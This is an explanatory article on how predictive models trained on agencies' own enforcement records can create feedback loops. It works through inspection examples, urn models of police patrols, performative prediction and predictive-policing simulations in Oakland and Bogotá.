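# Feedback loops when government agencies train AI models on their own enforcement records

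## How enforcement records are made and how a model can shape the next ones

Government agencies keep records of their enforcement work, including stops, arrests, inspections, tax audits, fraud investigations and case notes. Some agencies now use these records to train models that suggest where officials should look next. Karanicolas (2024) gives several American examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the financial markets, uses a tool that draws on historical data to flag suspicious company filings. The Environmental Protection Agency tested a model for choosing which facilities to inspect and reported a 47% improvement in detecting violations of a federal waste law.

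Agencies have few inspectors and many places to inspect, so a model that helps choose where to inspect is appealing. But enforcement records show only the violations an agency found, and an agency finds violations mostly where it looks. If a model trained on those records decides where officials look next, its errors can produce data that seem to confirm them. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's output affects which data an agency records, and those data train or inform the next model. Most of the research concerns older statistical models. There is little public evidence of agencies training large language models (models trained on large amounts of text to read and write) on enforcement records.

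### From a visit to a record

A violation becomes a record only after several steps. A complaint, a rota, a supervisor's hunch or a model's score directs attention to a person, a business or a street. An official then goes to look and records the result, whether or not they found anything, in the categories the agency provides. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for language models in environmental enforcement, covers much the same steps, from discovering risks and checking complaints through inspection and evidence to the final decision.

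An enforcement record can depend heavily on which inspector makes it. Chicago's health department inspects more than 15,000 restaurants and other food businesses, and in 2015 it began using a model to help schedule routine visits. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019), in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, examined the data behind the model. The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups by how often they cited businesses. The most lenient group recorded a critical violation, meaning an immediate health hazard, in 2.4% of inspections, and the strictest group did so in 40.6%. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between businesses, since the groups did not visit the same ones. But such differences are unlikely to explain all of a seventeenfold gap, and Kannan and colleagues point to a Tennessee study in which the results of 190 inspectors also varied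 widely.

Counting rules can also affect the numbers. In England and Wales, police-recorded robberies of business property rose by 67% in the year to June 2026. In April 2025 the Home Office, the interior ministry, had clarified to police forces that a thief who threatens a shop worker has committed robbery. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), in *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), names this clarification as one cause of the rise. The ONS describes police-recorded figures in general as "better indicators of police activity than crime trends", but for homicide, weapons offences and robbery it prefers police data to its own household survey.

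Who noticed the violation also matters. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) separates discovered incidents, which enter the records because officials were there to find them, from reported incidents, which enter because a member of the public told the agency. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes offences that a victim reports, such as theft, from offences such as drug possession, where the police may already have caught the offender when they open the record.

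Counts of discovered incidents depend on where officers go and what they do. The number of drug seizures, for instance, depends partly on police and Border Force activity, and the Home Office warns in *Seizures of drugs in England and Wales financial year ending 2025* (2026) against treating it as a measure of how common drugs are. Reported incidents do not depend directly on where officials go, but they are skewed in other ways. Jurkevicius and Hsu (2026), in *Automated Call for Action*, cite a national Chinese dataset in which the number of environmental complaints varied with income and internet access, and inspectors could not verify about a quarter of the complaints. A single complaint can also lead to both kinds of record, as when an inspector responding to a resident's report of a smell finds a leaking drum that nobody had mentioned.

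The agency therefore has outcomes only for the cases its officials chose to examine. Such data are said to have selective labels, a label being the outcome that a model learns to predict. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain the problem. A court would like to predict which defendants will fail to appear for trial, but nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have appeared. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a closely related problem in medicine, called verification bias, back to 1983. Estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they selected for further testing. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists policing, child welfare and financial auditing among the fields with selective labels.

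An analyst who forgets about selective labels may treat a business with no recorded violation as compliant, when it may never have been inspected. A good score on past records can also mislead the analyst into concluding that the model works, because the test cases were selected in the same way as the training cases. The score is evidence of how the model performs on the sort of business that inspectors already visit, but it is weak evidence of how the model performs on others.

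### Two districts with the same rate of violations

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 1,000 businesses, and 10% of the businesses in each break the rules. For some historical reason, such as their office being in North, inspectors make 300 visits there and 100 in South. If they pick businesses at random and miss nothing, they can expect to find 30 violations in North and 10 in South. North would then have three times as many recorded violations, although the true rates are equal. Ensign and colleagues similarly point out that if a police force sends officers to one of two areas 90% of the time, it should expect to discover nine times as many incidents there, even if crime is equally common in both.

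Suppose a model now allocates the next 400 visits, and a tenth of the businesses in each district are again breaking the rules. The result depends on how the agency turns records into visits.

| Round and rule | Visits in North | Visits in South | Found in North | Found in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, before the model | 300 | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Round 2, visits in proportion to recorded violations | 300 | 100 | 30 | 10 |
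| Round 2, all visits to the top-ranked district | 400 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Round 2, visits in proportion to violations found per visit | 200 | 200 | 20 | 20 |

The skew in round 1 is inherited bias. Inspectors produced it before any model influenced their inspections, and a model trained on their records learns it.

When an agency allocates visits in proportion to recorded violations, the loop preserves that bias. North has three quarters of the recorded violations, so it gets three quarters of the visits, and inspectors record three quarters of the new violations there. The skew neither grows nor shrinks, because the new records repeat the old split instead of moving towards the true one. If the inspectors had started with 350 visits and 50, the split would have stayed at 350 and 50. This result assumes equal violation rates and no random variation in what inspectors find. Ensign and colleagues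 drop those assumptions in an urn model, in which drawing a coloured ball represents choosing where to patrol.

When all 400 visits go to the district with the most recorded violations, the loop amplifies the bias. A hundred businesses in South still break the rules, but the new data include none of them because only a visit there could produce a discovered incident. A loop is called runaway if it keeps moving inspections further from the true distribution of violations in this way.

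The last row of the table shows that a loop need not do harm. Thirty violations in 300 visits and ten in 100 are both rates of 10%, so a model that uses violations per visit splits the next round evenly and removes the inherited bias. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, likewise find that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce bias. This correction works only if the agency kept a record of the 360 first-round visits that found no violations and its inspectors chose businesses at random. If they went to the most suspicious businesses first, the rate per visit applies to those businesses, not to the whole district.

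Persistent bias does not prove that a loop exists. An agency could train a model only once, on the round 1 records, and follow its advice to split visits 300 to 100 every year. The visit counts would be the same as under the proportional rule, but no new records would reach the model. Under Pagan and colleagues' definition, a loop through the model exists only when the data added at retraining depend on the model-based decision.

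Whether a one-off correction lasts also depends on the kind of loop. In this simple arithmetic, if the agency resets the split to 200 visits per district, the proportional rule keeps it there. The rule that sends everyone to the top-ranked district undoes the correction as soon as inspectors happen to find more violations in one district than in the other. If they find 21 in one and 20 in the other, the next 400 visits all go to the district with 21.

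The example also ignores how real businesses may react to inspections. Pagan and colleagues describe a setting in which violations fall where inspectors go and rise where they stay away. Violations in South would then rise while inspectors recorded fewer of them.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval

A simple formula could apply any of the rules in the table. A large language model can receive enforcement records through fine-tuning or retrieval, and the difference matters when tracing a loop.

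Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. An agency might pair each closed case file with the outcome its officials recorded. It would then adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), or add a few new ones, until the model predicts those outcomes well. Any skew in the files can affect the weights, and deleting a file from the agency's database does not undo its effect on the model.

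Retrieval does not change a model's weights. A search program selects documents and adds them to the prompt, the text the model uses to answer. *AI Insights*, a UK government guidance document, describes the technique similarly. Jurkevicius and Hsu built a prototype that uses retrieval for Dutch environmental inspectors, with public data on two coke plants at a steelworks. When a plant notifies the authorities of an unusual incident, the system matches the notification with weather data, air quality readings and residents' complaints. It then retrieves relevant passages from 42 permit conditions, and the language model writes a report on the incident. Another report covers the whole period and ends with a recommendation on whether to investigate.

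When Jurkevicius and Hsu removed the air quality data from the prompt, their prototype's recommendations changed more than when they removed any other type of evidence. Removing the details of complaints had no measurable effect. Still, the prototype leaves little room for a loop like the one between North and South, because the plant's operator files the notifications and the permit conditions do not depend on where inspectors went last month. An agency that retrieved past inspection reports instead would be more exposed to such a loop. A site with many reports would supply more passages that look like evidence, so the model would be more likely to recommend investigating it, and the investigation would add another report. This could happen without any retraining. It is an inference from how retrieval works, and Jurkevicius and Hsu did not test it.

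### Four questions for an assessor

Someone judging whether a feedback loop exists can work through four questions in order, because each answer limits how the next can be interpreted. Chicago's restaurant model shows how the questions apply.

1. **What does the agency record?** An assessor needs to know whether the records include visits that found nothing, what prompted each visit and who made it. Chicago's data do well here. They cover routine inspections whatever the result, and the department kept complaint inspections out of the training data to avoid importing the habits of people who complain.

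2. **What does the agency train the model to predict?** In Chicago the target was whether an inspector would cite a critical violation, which is not quite the same as whether the food was safe. One of the inputs was the group of inspectors that had last visited. A last visit from the strictest group multiplied the predicted odds of a citation by about 4.7, even for a restaurant with no serious or critical violation on that visit. In a two-month test, Kannan and colleagues found, the model placed all 99 restaurants that this group had last inspected among the first 234 of 1,637 visits.

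3. **What does the output change?** Chicago's model changes the order of routine visits and leaves their frequency alone. Every restaurant still gets its inspection, so no district can vanish from the data as South did, and Kannan and colleagues judge the risk of a loop to be lower for that reason. The order has consequences all the same. Singh, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, simulated the schedule across nine parts of the city. Under the original schedule, all nine had detection times close to the average. Under the model's schedule, inspectors would have found critical violations faster than average in four parts and slower in five, with two of them at least ten days behind. Singh and colleagues trace this largely to the inspectors' different citation rates. A habit of recording had become a pattern of targeting.

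4. **Do the results return to training?** The training records in Chicago end in April 2014, before the department began using the model, so the model's output cannot have shaped them and the bias in them is inherited. Retraining on later inspections would open a narrow route for a loop. Inspectors do not see the risk scores, but Kannan and colleagues note that an inspector who finds a restaurant early in the schedule may guess why it is there and look harder. The extra citation would then enter the next training set as evidence that the model had been right.

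## Calculating when a loop distorts the picture

Ensign and colleagues built their urn model to describe police patrols, but the same arithmetic applies to any agency that sends officials to places in proportion to the violations it has recorded there. Unlike the North and South example, the model accounts for chance and for unequal rates of violations, so an assessor can use it to calculate where a loop ends up.

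### Patrols as draws from an urn

An urn holds red and black balls. Each red ball represents a recorded incident in area A, and each black ball represents one in area B. Every morning, a police force with a single officer draws a ball at random, notes its colour, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area. The force adds another ball of that colour only if the officer discovers a crime there.

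The share of red balls is therefore both the force's estimate of how much of the crime happens in A and the chance that the officer goes to A tomorrow. Ensign and colleagues want each area to receive patrols in proportion to its crime. They write λ_A and λ_B for the chance that a patrol in each area comes across a crime, so A's fair share of the patrols is λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). They also assume, in the police's favor, that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, so any distortion comes from the starting records, luck or the loop.

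When the two rates are equal, the fair share is one half. Whenever the force adds a ball, the chance that it is red equals the current share of red balls. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. Its red share does settle down in the long run, but it can settle anywhere. The final value is a random draw from a beta distribution, a family of distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1. If the urn starts with n_A red and n_B black balls, the probability density of a final share x is proportional to

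x^(n_A − 1) × (1 − x)^(n_B − 1)

The crime rate does not appear in this formula. It affects how quickly the share settles and nothing else.

If the starting balls are 30 red for A and 10 black for B, matching the violations that inspectors found in North and South, A's final share of patrols is 75% on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. B gets the majority in only about one run in 2,000. With three red balls and one black, A's average share is still 75%, but B gets the majority in one run in eight. With one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. The final split therefore tends to stay close to the initial one when the record is long, but depends heavily on the first few chance discoveries when it is short. Two police forces with identical territory could end up with quite different maps of crime, and neither could tell from its own records that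 the areas are the same.

### A difference of one percentage point

Now suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. A's fair share is 10/21, or 47.6%. The chance that the next new ball is red becomes

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

where n_A and n_B are now the current numbers of balls. From an even start this is also 47.6%, which sounds right. But the new balls tip the urn slightly towards B, so B gets slightly more patrols, and those patrols find crime at a slightly higher rate. The force would have to reach exactly 47.6% and stay there, and nothing in the rule holds it there. Using a general theorem about urns, Ensign and colleagues show that the share of patrols going to B tends to 100% with probability 1. An area with 52.4% of the crime ends up with all the police.

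That theorem describes an endless run of patrols, but an agency needs to know how long the drift takes. On average, each time the number of red balls grows by 1%, the number of black balls grows by about 1.1%. The number of red balls must therefore grow by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, for the ratio of black to red to double. An urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour would need about 2.9 million patrols before B's share of patrols reached two thirds. At one patrol a day, that would take nearly 8,000 years.

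If the urn starts with 300 red balls and 100 black, the number of red balls must grow by a factor of 3^10, or 59,049, before B draws level. With rates this close, a force that keeps all its records would in practice see no runaway, and the old skew in favour of A would last more or less indefinitely.

If a force instead discards old records and retrains only on the latest round, and each round includes a large number of patrols, the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a factor of 1.1 every round. From an even start, B has more than two thirds of the patrols after eight rounds and more than 90% after 24, which is two years if the force retrains monthly. From a start of three to one in favour of A, B overtakes A in the twelfth round and its share keeps growing.

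One of the first things to ask about a suspected loop is therefore how far back the training data go. Ensign and colleagues simulated forgetting by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. They meant this to imitate the limited training window of PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur.

### Adding what the public reports

Residents can report a crime in A while the officer is in B, so reported incidents pull the urn back towards the truth. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for how far. It uses these quantities:

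- d_A and d_B are the rates at which patrols discover incidents in A and B.
- r_A and r_B are the rates at which residents report incidents there.
- w_d and w_r are the weights that the data give to discovered and reported incidents, and they add up to 1.
- x is the share of patrols that go to A.

A day's patrol in A adds, on average, w_d d_A + w_r r_A red balls and w_r r_B black ones. A patrol in B adds w_r r_A red balls and w_d d_B + w_r r_B black ones. The share stops moving when new red balls arrive in the same proportion as the red balls already in the urn:

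x = (w_d d_A x + w_r r_A) / (w_d d_A x + w_d d_B (1 − x) + w_r r_A + w_r r_B)

This is a quadratic equation in x. Let A be the area with the lower discovery rate, and write R = w_r (r_A + r_B) for the total weight of reports and Δ = w_d (d_B − d_A) for the weighted gap in discoveries. The solution is

x* = ν − √(ν² − w_r r_A / Δ), where ν = 1/2 + R / (2Δ)

Here x* is the limiting share of patrols that go to A. Suppose the true rates are 30% in A and 70% in B, discoveries by patrols and reports from residents both accurately reflect those rates, and the two sources are weighted equally. Then R = 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 and Δ = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so ν = 1.75. The last term under the root is 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75. This gives x* = 1.75 − √2.3125, or about 0.23, so A gets about 23% of the patrols when it should get 30%.

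| Weight of reports (w_r) | A's patrols when the rates are 30% and 70% | A's patrols when the rates are 10% and 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the fair share) | 30% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 7% | 38% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 9% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even a small weight on reports prevents a complete runaway, but it isn't enough for an accurate picture. When reports are plentiful, A receives roughly R / (R + Δ) of its fair share. The result is close to fair if reports outweigh the gap in discoveries, or if there is hardly any gap. Ensign and colleagues point out that this is awkward, because a force has most use for a predictive model when its areas differ.

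They also observe that the urn comes close to the right answer when almost all the crime is in one area. That is true in percentage points, but the error is large relative to the quieter area's share. With rates of 1% and 99% and equal weights, A should get 1% of the patrols but gets about 0.5%.

The weight w_r in the formula differs from the fraction of records that came from the public, because residents report from both areas every day while the officer makes discoveries in only one. In the 30% and 70% case with equal weights, reports make up about 62% of the new data once the urn has settled. When w_r is 10%, they make up about 14%.

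### Discounting discoveries from places visited often

The standard urn goes wrong because it adds a red ball only when the officer goes to A, with probability x, and then finds a crime there, with probability λ_A. The count therefore measures x × λ_A, but the force wants to know λ_A. Ensign and colleagues correct this with a second draw. When the officer discovers a crime, the force draws another ball and records the discovery only if this ball is the other colour.

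If 90% of patrols go to A, the force now drops 90% of what they discover there and 10% of what they discover in B. In any round, it adds a red ball with probability x × λ_A × (1 − x) and a black ball with probability (1 − x) × λ_B × x. The shared factor x(1 − x) cancels in the ratio of the two, leaving λ_A to λ_B. New balls therefore arrive in the true ratio however unevenly the patrols are split, and they eventually far outnumber the starting balls.

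A force could instead keep every discovery and weight it by one divided by the chance of a patrol in that area. Survey statisticians have used this method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since 1952 to analyse samples in which some people were more likely to be picked than others. Dividing violations by visits, as in the example of North and South, has much the same effect, but the second draw needs only the counts of incidents and the chance of each patrol, without a log of visits that found nothing.

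With patrols split 90 to 10 between two areas with equal crime rates, the correction discards 82% of the force's discoveries. It can also be slow. An urn that starts with 30 red and 10 black balls, with a true rate of 10% in both areas, needs roughly 3,400 patrols to bring A's share down from 75% to 55%. Weighting keeps every discovery, but a single discovery in a rarely visited area can then count for as much as dozens elsewhere, which makes the estimate unstable. Neither method works for an area that is no longer patrolled, because it produces no discoveries. The force would need some other reason to go there, such as a random visit.

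Both methods also require the true probability of each patrol. If a supervisor regularly overrides the model, the model's figures won't match that probability and shouldn't be used.

When the data include reports, the force should apply the second draw only to discoveries. The urn then gains red and black balls in the true ratio from both discoveries and reports, and converges to the fair share. For this case, Ensign and colleagues also give reports from the unvisited area full weight instead of w_r. That step restores the true ratio when used without the second draw, but the two together overcorrect. With rates of 30% and 70% and equal weights, A would end up with about 34% of the patrols instead of 30%. With rates as close as those in their simulations, the error would be only about two percentage points, which is easy to miss in noisy results.

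### Relaxing the assumptions

Ensign and colleagues assume that reports follow true crime rates, though they acknowledge considerable evidence against this. Suppose a patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either area, but residents of A report half as often as residents of B. The equation for x then reduces to r_A / (r_A + r_B), and A gets one third of the patrols instead of half. This holds for any nonzero weight on reports, because with equal rates, discoveries reproduce the existing split and only reports change it. If both true rates are 10% and the weights are equal, the second draw raises A's share only to about 37%. Reports are a good guide to where crime occurs only if people in different places are about equally willing to call.

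The urn model also uses only counts. A real system might also use the type of business, the season or the age of a building, but Ensign and colleagues leave such systems for later work. Extra information could weaken a loop by letting a model base its predictions for a neglected district on similar places. It will not help much if the model still predicts the number of recorded incidents, because it will then mostly improve predictions of where officials will go.

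Deterrence makes more difference. The urn model assumes that patrols have no effect on crime, but police presumably hope to reduce it. Suppose the crime rates are again 10% in A and 11% in B, and that sending every patrol to an area would halve its crime rate, with smaller shares of the patrols having proportionally smaller effects. As B attracts patrols, crime there falls until a patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either area. That happens when A has about 43% of the patrols, and the urn stays close to that split. Deterrence prevents a complete runaway if sending every patrol to B would cut crime there by more than about a tenth, which would bring B's rate below A's. With rates of 30% and 70%, the cut would have to exceed 57%. Runaway loops are therefore most plausible where officials' presence changes behaviour little or where the true rates are far apart.

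Deterrence can also make crime rise and fall in waves. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) simulates this effect with police who respond to outdated crime data. They suppress the current hotspot but arrive too late to stop another from forming elsewhere. Average crime was about 1.03 on the model's scale, lower than the 1.2 under a fixed deployment but higher than the 0.92 under an ideal deployment with complete, immediate data. An assessor who looks only for a steady drift into one area would miss this kind of loop. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of research on predictions that influence their own outcomes, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call a loop "self-negating" if acting on a prediction prevents the predicted event, and self-fulfilling if it brings the event about.

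Finally, the urn model assumes that a force assigns patrols in proportion to past counts. A force that sent every patrol to the area with the higher count would become locked into patrolling one area much sooner. A force that reserved a tenth of its patrols for each area would limit how far the loop could go, but its counts would still be skewed.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Decision making with limited feedback*, propose dropping the proportional rule. They treat each deployment as a choice whose value the police must learn by trying it. The police want to minimise the crimes they miss, which they cannot observe, but they can count the officers who found nothing to do.

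Suppose three areas have two, one and four crimes, each officer can catch one, and the force sends one officer to the first area, three to the second and none to the third. It misses five crimes. Four officers had to miss at least three, so two of the misses were avoidable, matching the two idle officers in the second area. Ensign and colleagues prove that the difference in missed crimes between two deployments always equals the difference in idle officers. An algorithm can therefore learn from discoveries alone, and its average shortfall against the best fixed deployment shrinks towards zero over time. To achieve this, it must keep trying deployments that currently look worse, which a rule based on past counts stops doing once one area dominates.

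### When retraining settles down

Agencies often retrain a model when its predictions stop matching new data. If the model itself is changing the data, retraining may never catch up. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when it does. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

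In the urn model, when crime rates are equal and all the data come from crimes that patrols discover, every split of patrols is stable in this sense, including the earlier split of 300 visits to North and 100 to South. When the rates differ, sending every patrol to the area with the higher rate is also stable.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. They concern the loss, which is the measure of error that training minimises:

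- Small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. The number ε measures this sensitivity.
- The loss has a strong curve around its minimum, like a steep bowl, so that one model is clearly the best. The number γ measures the curvature.
- The slope of the loss changes gradually as the model or the data change. The number β limits how fast it can change.

Retraining converges if ε is smaller than γ / β. Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ / γ. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

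"Performative Prediction" gives an example about a biased coin that can be applied to inspections. Suppose that, without a model, inspectors would record violations at 60% of one type of business and 40% of another. A model predicts a rate of 50% plus θ for the first type and 50% minus θ for the second. Inspectors then look harder at the first type and less hard at the second, which raises the first recorded rate by 0.3 × θ and lowers the second by the same amount. Retraining on these records sets the new θ to 0.1 + 0.3 × the old θ. Starting from zero, θ rises to 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, and settles at about 0.143.

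The stable model predicts violations at 64.3% of one type and 35.7% of the other, and the new records match those rates exactly, so the model would pass any accuracy check against the agency's own data. Yet the gap between the two rates is 8.6 percentage points wider than it would have been without the model, because of how hard inspectors looked.

In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable models to echo chambers, where "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs". If an agency retrains its model and nothing changes, the model is stable but may still be wrong.

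Choosing the model with the smallest error on the data it produces would not solve this. In the example, that model has θ = 0.25 and predicts 75% and 25%. The recorded rates would then be 67.5% and 32.5%, so its predictions do not match even the records. Its average error is still lower, because pushing the two types' recorded rates further apart makes each outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits a model to the data as they are, from steering, which changes the data to make them easier to predict. For an agency that wants to know where violations happen, steering is the wrong way to improve a score.

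A stable model also doesn't necessarily score well by this measure. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable models are close to the best-scoring ones when the data respond weakly enough to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example with stronger responses in which retraining still converges to a stable model, the one with the largest error.

Sharp cut-offs are a common reason the convergence conditions fail. Suppose an agency inspects a sector only if its predicted risk is at least one half, and every firm complies when it expects inspections and breaks the rules otherwise. If the model predicts high risk, the next data contain no violations, so retraining lowers the prediction to zero. Inspections then stop, violations return and retraining raises the prediction to one. Perdomo and colleagues use the same mathematical example to show that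 retraining can alternate between these two predictions for ever and be wrong every time.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, found a way round this. The agency keeps the models from its successive retrainings and picks one at random for each prediction. If the training method does nearly as well over time as the best single model chosen in hindsight, the mixture is stable on average, however people respond. A version of the result also covers data that depend on the whole history of past models. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) introduced this setting in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, and it resembles the urn with its accumulated balls.

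Farina and Perdomo conclude that common training methods prevent "runaway feedback loops", by which they mean loops in which the agency keeps having to revise its model. An urn that sends every patrol to B meets their standard because it no longer needs revising, but it is a clear example of the kind of runaway loop that matters for enforcement. Farina and Perdomo also say plainly that stable models can be the worst available.

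### When over-searching lowers predicted risk

In the urn model, extra attention makes an area look worse. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that it can also make a group look better, depending on what the agency trains its AI model to predict. The paper studies police searches for contraband. It assumes that officers search people who seem likely enough to be carrying something, but apply a lower threshold to Black people. It also assumes that officers act on information missing from the data, such as how someone is behaving.

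Suppose two groups of 100 people look identical in the records. In each group, 20 people are behaving suspiciously. Half of those 20 carry contraband, as do 5% of the other 80, so each group has 14 carriers. Officers search only the 20 suspicious people in one group and find contraband on 10, but search everybody in the other group and find it on 14.

| What the agency trains the model to predict | Group searched selectively | Group in which officers search everyone |
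|---|---|---|
| Whether a searched person carries contraband | 50% | 14% |
| Whether officers search the person | 20% | 100% |
| Whether officers find contraband, counting unsearched people as clean | 10% | 14% |

A model trained only on searched people rates the over-searched group as much safer than the other group, although the two are the same. This happens because searching everyone in that group included many innocent people, which lowered its hit rate. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They prove that, in general in their model, more officer bias against a group either lowers its predicted risk or leaves it unchanged. The other two ways of training have the opposite effect, so the model inherits the officers' bias.

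The urn belongs in the last row of the table because an unvisited place adds nothing to the count, just like a place with no crime. An agency that divides discoveries by visits to get a hit rate moves to the first row. If officials do not choose cases at random, that rate can make the less-inspected area look worse than it is. In the example, the hit rate is correct for the over-searched group and far too high for the other.

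Rambachan and Roth checked the result with records from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013, which covered more than four million stops and 350,000 searches. They took stops that had led to a search and treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the information missing from the data. They then created artificial sets of records by deleting half the searches, varying which ones they deleted so that Black people made up between 80% and 95% of the searches that remained. As that proportion rose, a model trained on the remaining searches placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models trained in the other two ways placed more of them there. The people and search results are real, but Rambachan and Roth added the bias themselves, so the simulation confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how biased New York's police were.

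The bias reversal result compares more biased officers with less biased ones, and it does not show that the resulting model is fair. It also assumes that officers record what they find honestly and evenly. Chicago's food inspectors, whose citation rates differed so widely, may well break that assumption, and an inspector who is quicker to write up one group raises that group's predicted risk rather than lowering it. Rambachan and Roth also show that the effect can run in either direction if the model cannot use group membership or infer it from other data.

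Rambachan and Roth study a single round of training, and repeated rounds could be unstable. Suppose officers in the example respond to the predictions of 50% and 14% by searching everyone in the group that looks riskier and only suspicious people in the other. The hit rates would then swap. If the agency retrained on the latest searches alone, the predictions would swap too, and officers would over-search first one group and then the other. Retraining on all past searches would dampen the swings. An agency's own measure of success may not lead it to choose the less biased algorithm either. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) applies Rambachan and Roth's distinction to hiring over time and finds that, where discrimination is strong enough, firms do better on average with the algorithm that passes the bias on.

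## Testing for a loop in predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past police records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. It creates a feedback loop only if past records shape the forecasts, the forecasts change where officers go, the officers' presence changes what the police record, and the new records shape the next forecasts. Researchers have simulated this process with data from several cities and run a randomised trial in Los Angeles, and journalists have collected millions of real forecasts. In each case, they observed some of the four steps and assumed or left out the rest.

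### Drug crime in Oakland

Much of the research concerns PredPol, because its founders published the algorithm. (The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023.) The algorithm divides a city into small squares and treats crimes like earthquakes, which often set off aftershocks nearby. The predicted rate of crime in square n at time t is

λ_n(t) = μ_n + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

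Here μ_n is the square's background rate, and the sum covers the crimes that police have recorded there, at times t_i. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. Over time the increase adds up to θ, the predicted number of further crimes that each crime sets off. The police then send extra patrols to the squares with the highest rates. The formula does not account for how many officers were in a square when the police recorded a crime, so a crime that a patrol discovers counts as much as one that a victim reports.

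In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran this algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To judge the result, they needed an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police. They combined a synthetic population, made up of invented residents who match the city's real demographics, with a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many residents used illegal drugs and where.

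Two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, while estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. The algorithm's predictions followed the police records, and in a simulation of 2011, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

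This first result concerns inherited bias, since no forecasts had influenced the records. The size of the measured gap depends on how good the comparison is. The survey was national, and the estimates mostly reflect where people live, but they may sell or carry drugs elsewhere. That could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of a 200-fold difference.

To study the loop, Lum and Isaac ran the simulation again, adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols and including the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. Compared with the first run, the forecasts increasingly concentrated crime in the squares the algorithm was already targeting. This shows how PredPol's algorithm responds if patrols raise recorded crime by a fifth, but not whether patrols in Oakland would have raised it that much, because the 20% was an assumption. The simulation was also milder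 than sending every inspector to North, since real records from the other squares kept arriving each day.

Critics of Lum and Isaac's study objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. HRDAG, the human rights group where the two worked, replies in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were very similar to what PredPol uses and included reports that led to no arrest. PredPol's maker advised police departments not to forecast offences that depend on officers' discretion, but let them decide. The Markup, an American news outlet, reported in 2021 that the software had made nearly 9,600 forecasts of drug-related offences in Piscataway, New Jersey.

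### Uneven reporting in Bogotá

The loop in the Oakland simulation should be much weaker for burglary or car theft, because victims supply most of the records. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, a 2024 paper on under-reporting, states that victims or witnesses make about 80% of crime reports and police on the scene make about 6%. But relying on reports from the public does not make the forecasts accurate.

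Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova showed this in *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems* (2021), a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. The city was a realistic setting. Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos (2018), in *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling*, had already built a PredPol-style model to help its police allocate patrols. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe how the Bogotá simulation worked:

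1. A self-exciting model, the same type as PredPol's, generated artificial crimes across the city.
2. The researchers deleted some of them so that each district matched its rate of victimisation. The remaining crimes served as the true ones.
3. They deleted more according to how often victims in each district report crimes. What was left served as the police data.
4. They trained two forecasting models on the police data, one self-exciting and one based on a simple moving average.

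Both models placed too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes, regardless of the true crime rate. The simulation included no arrests or patrols, so a loop cannot explain the error. Comparing districts can help identify unusual reporting patterns. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's records with those of similar areas, but warns that an unusual pattern is not an estimate of missing crime.

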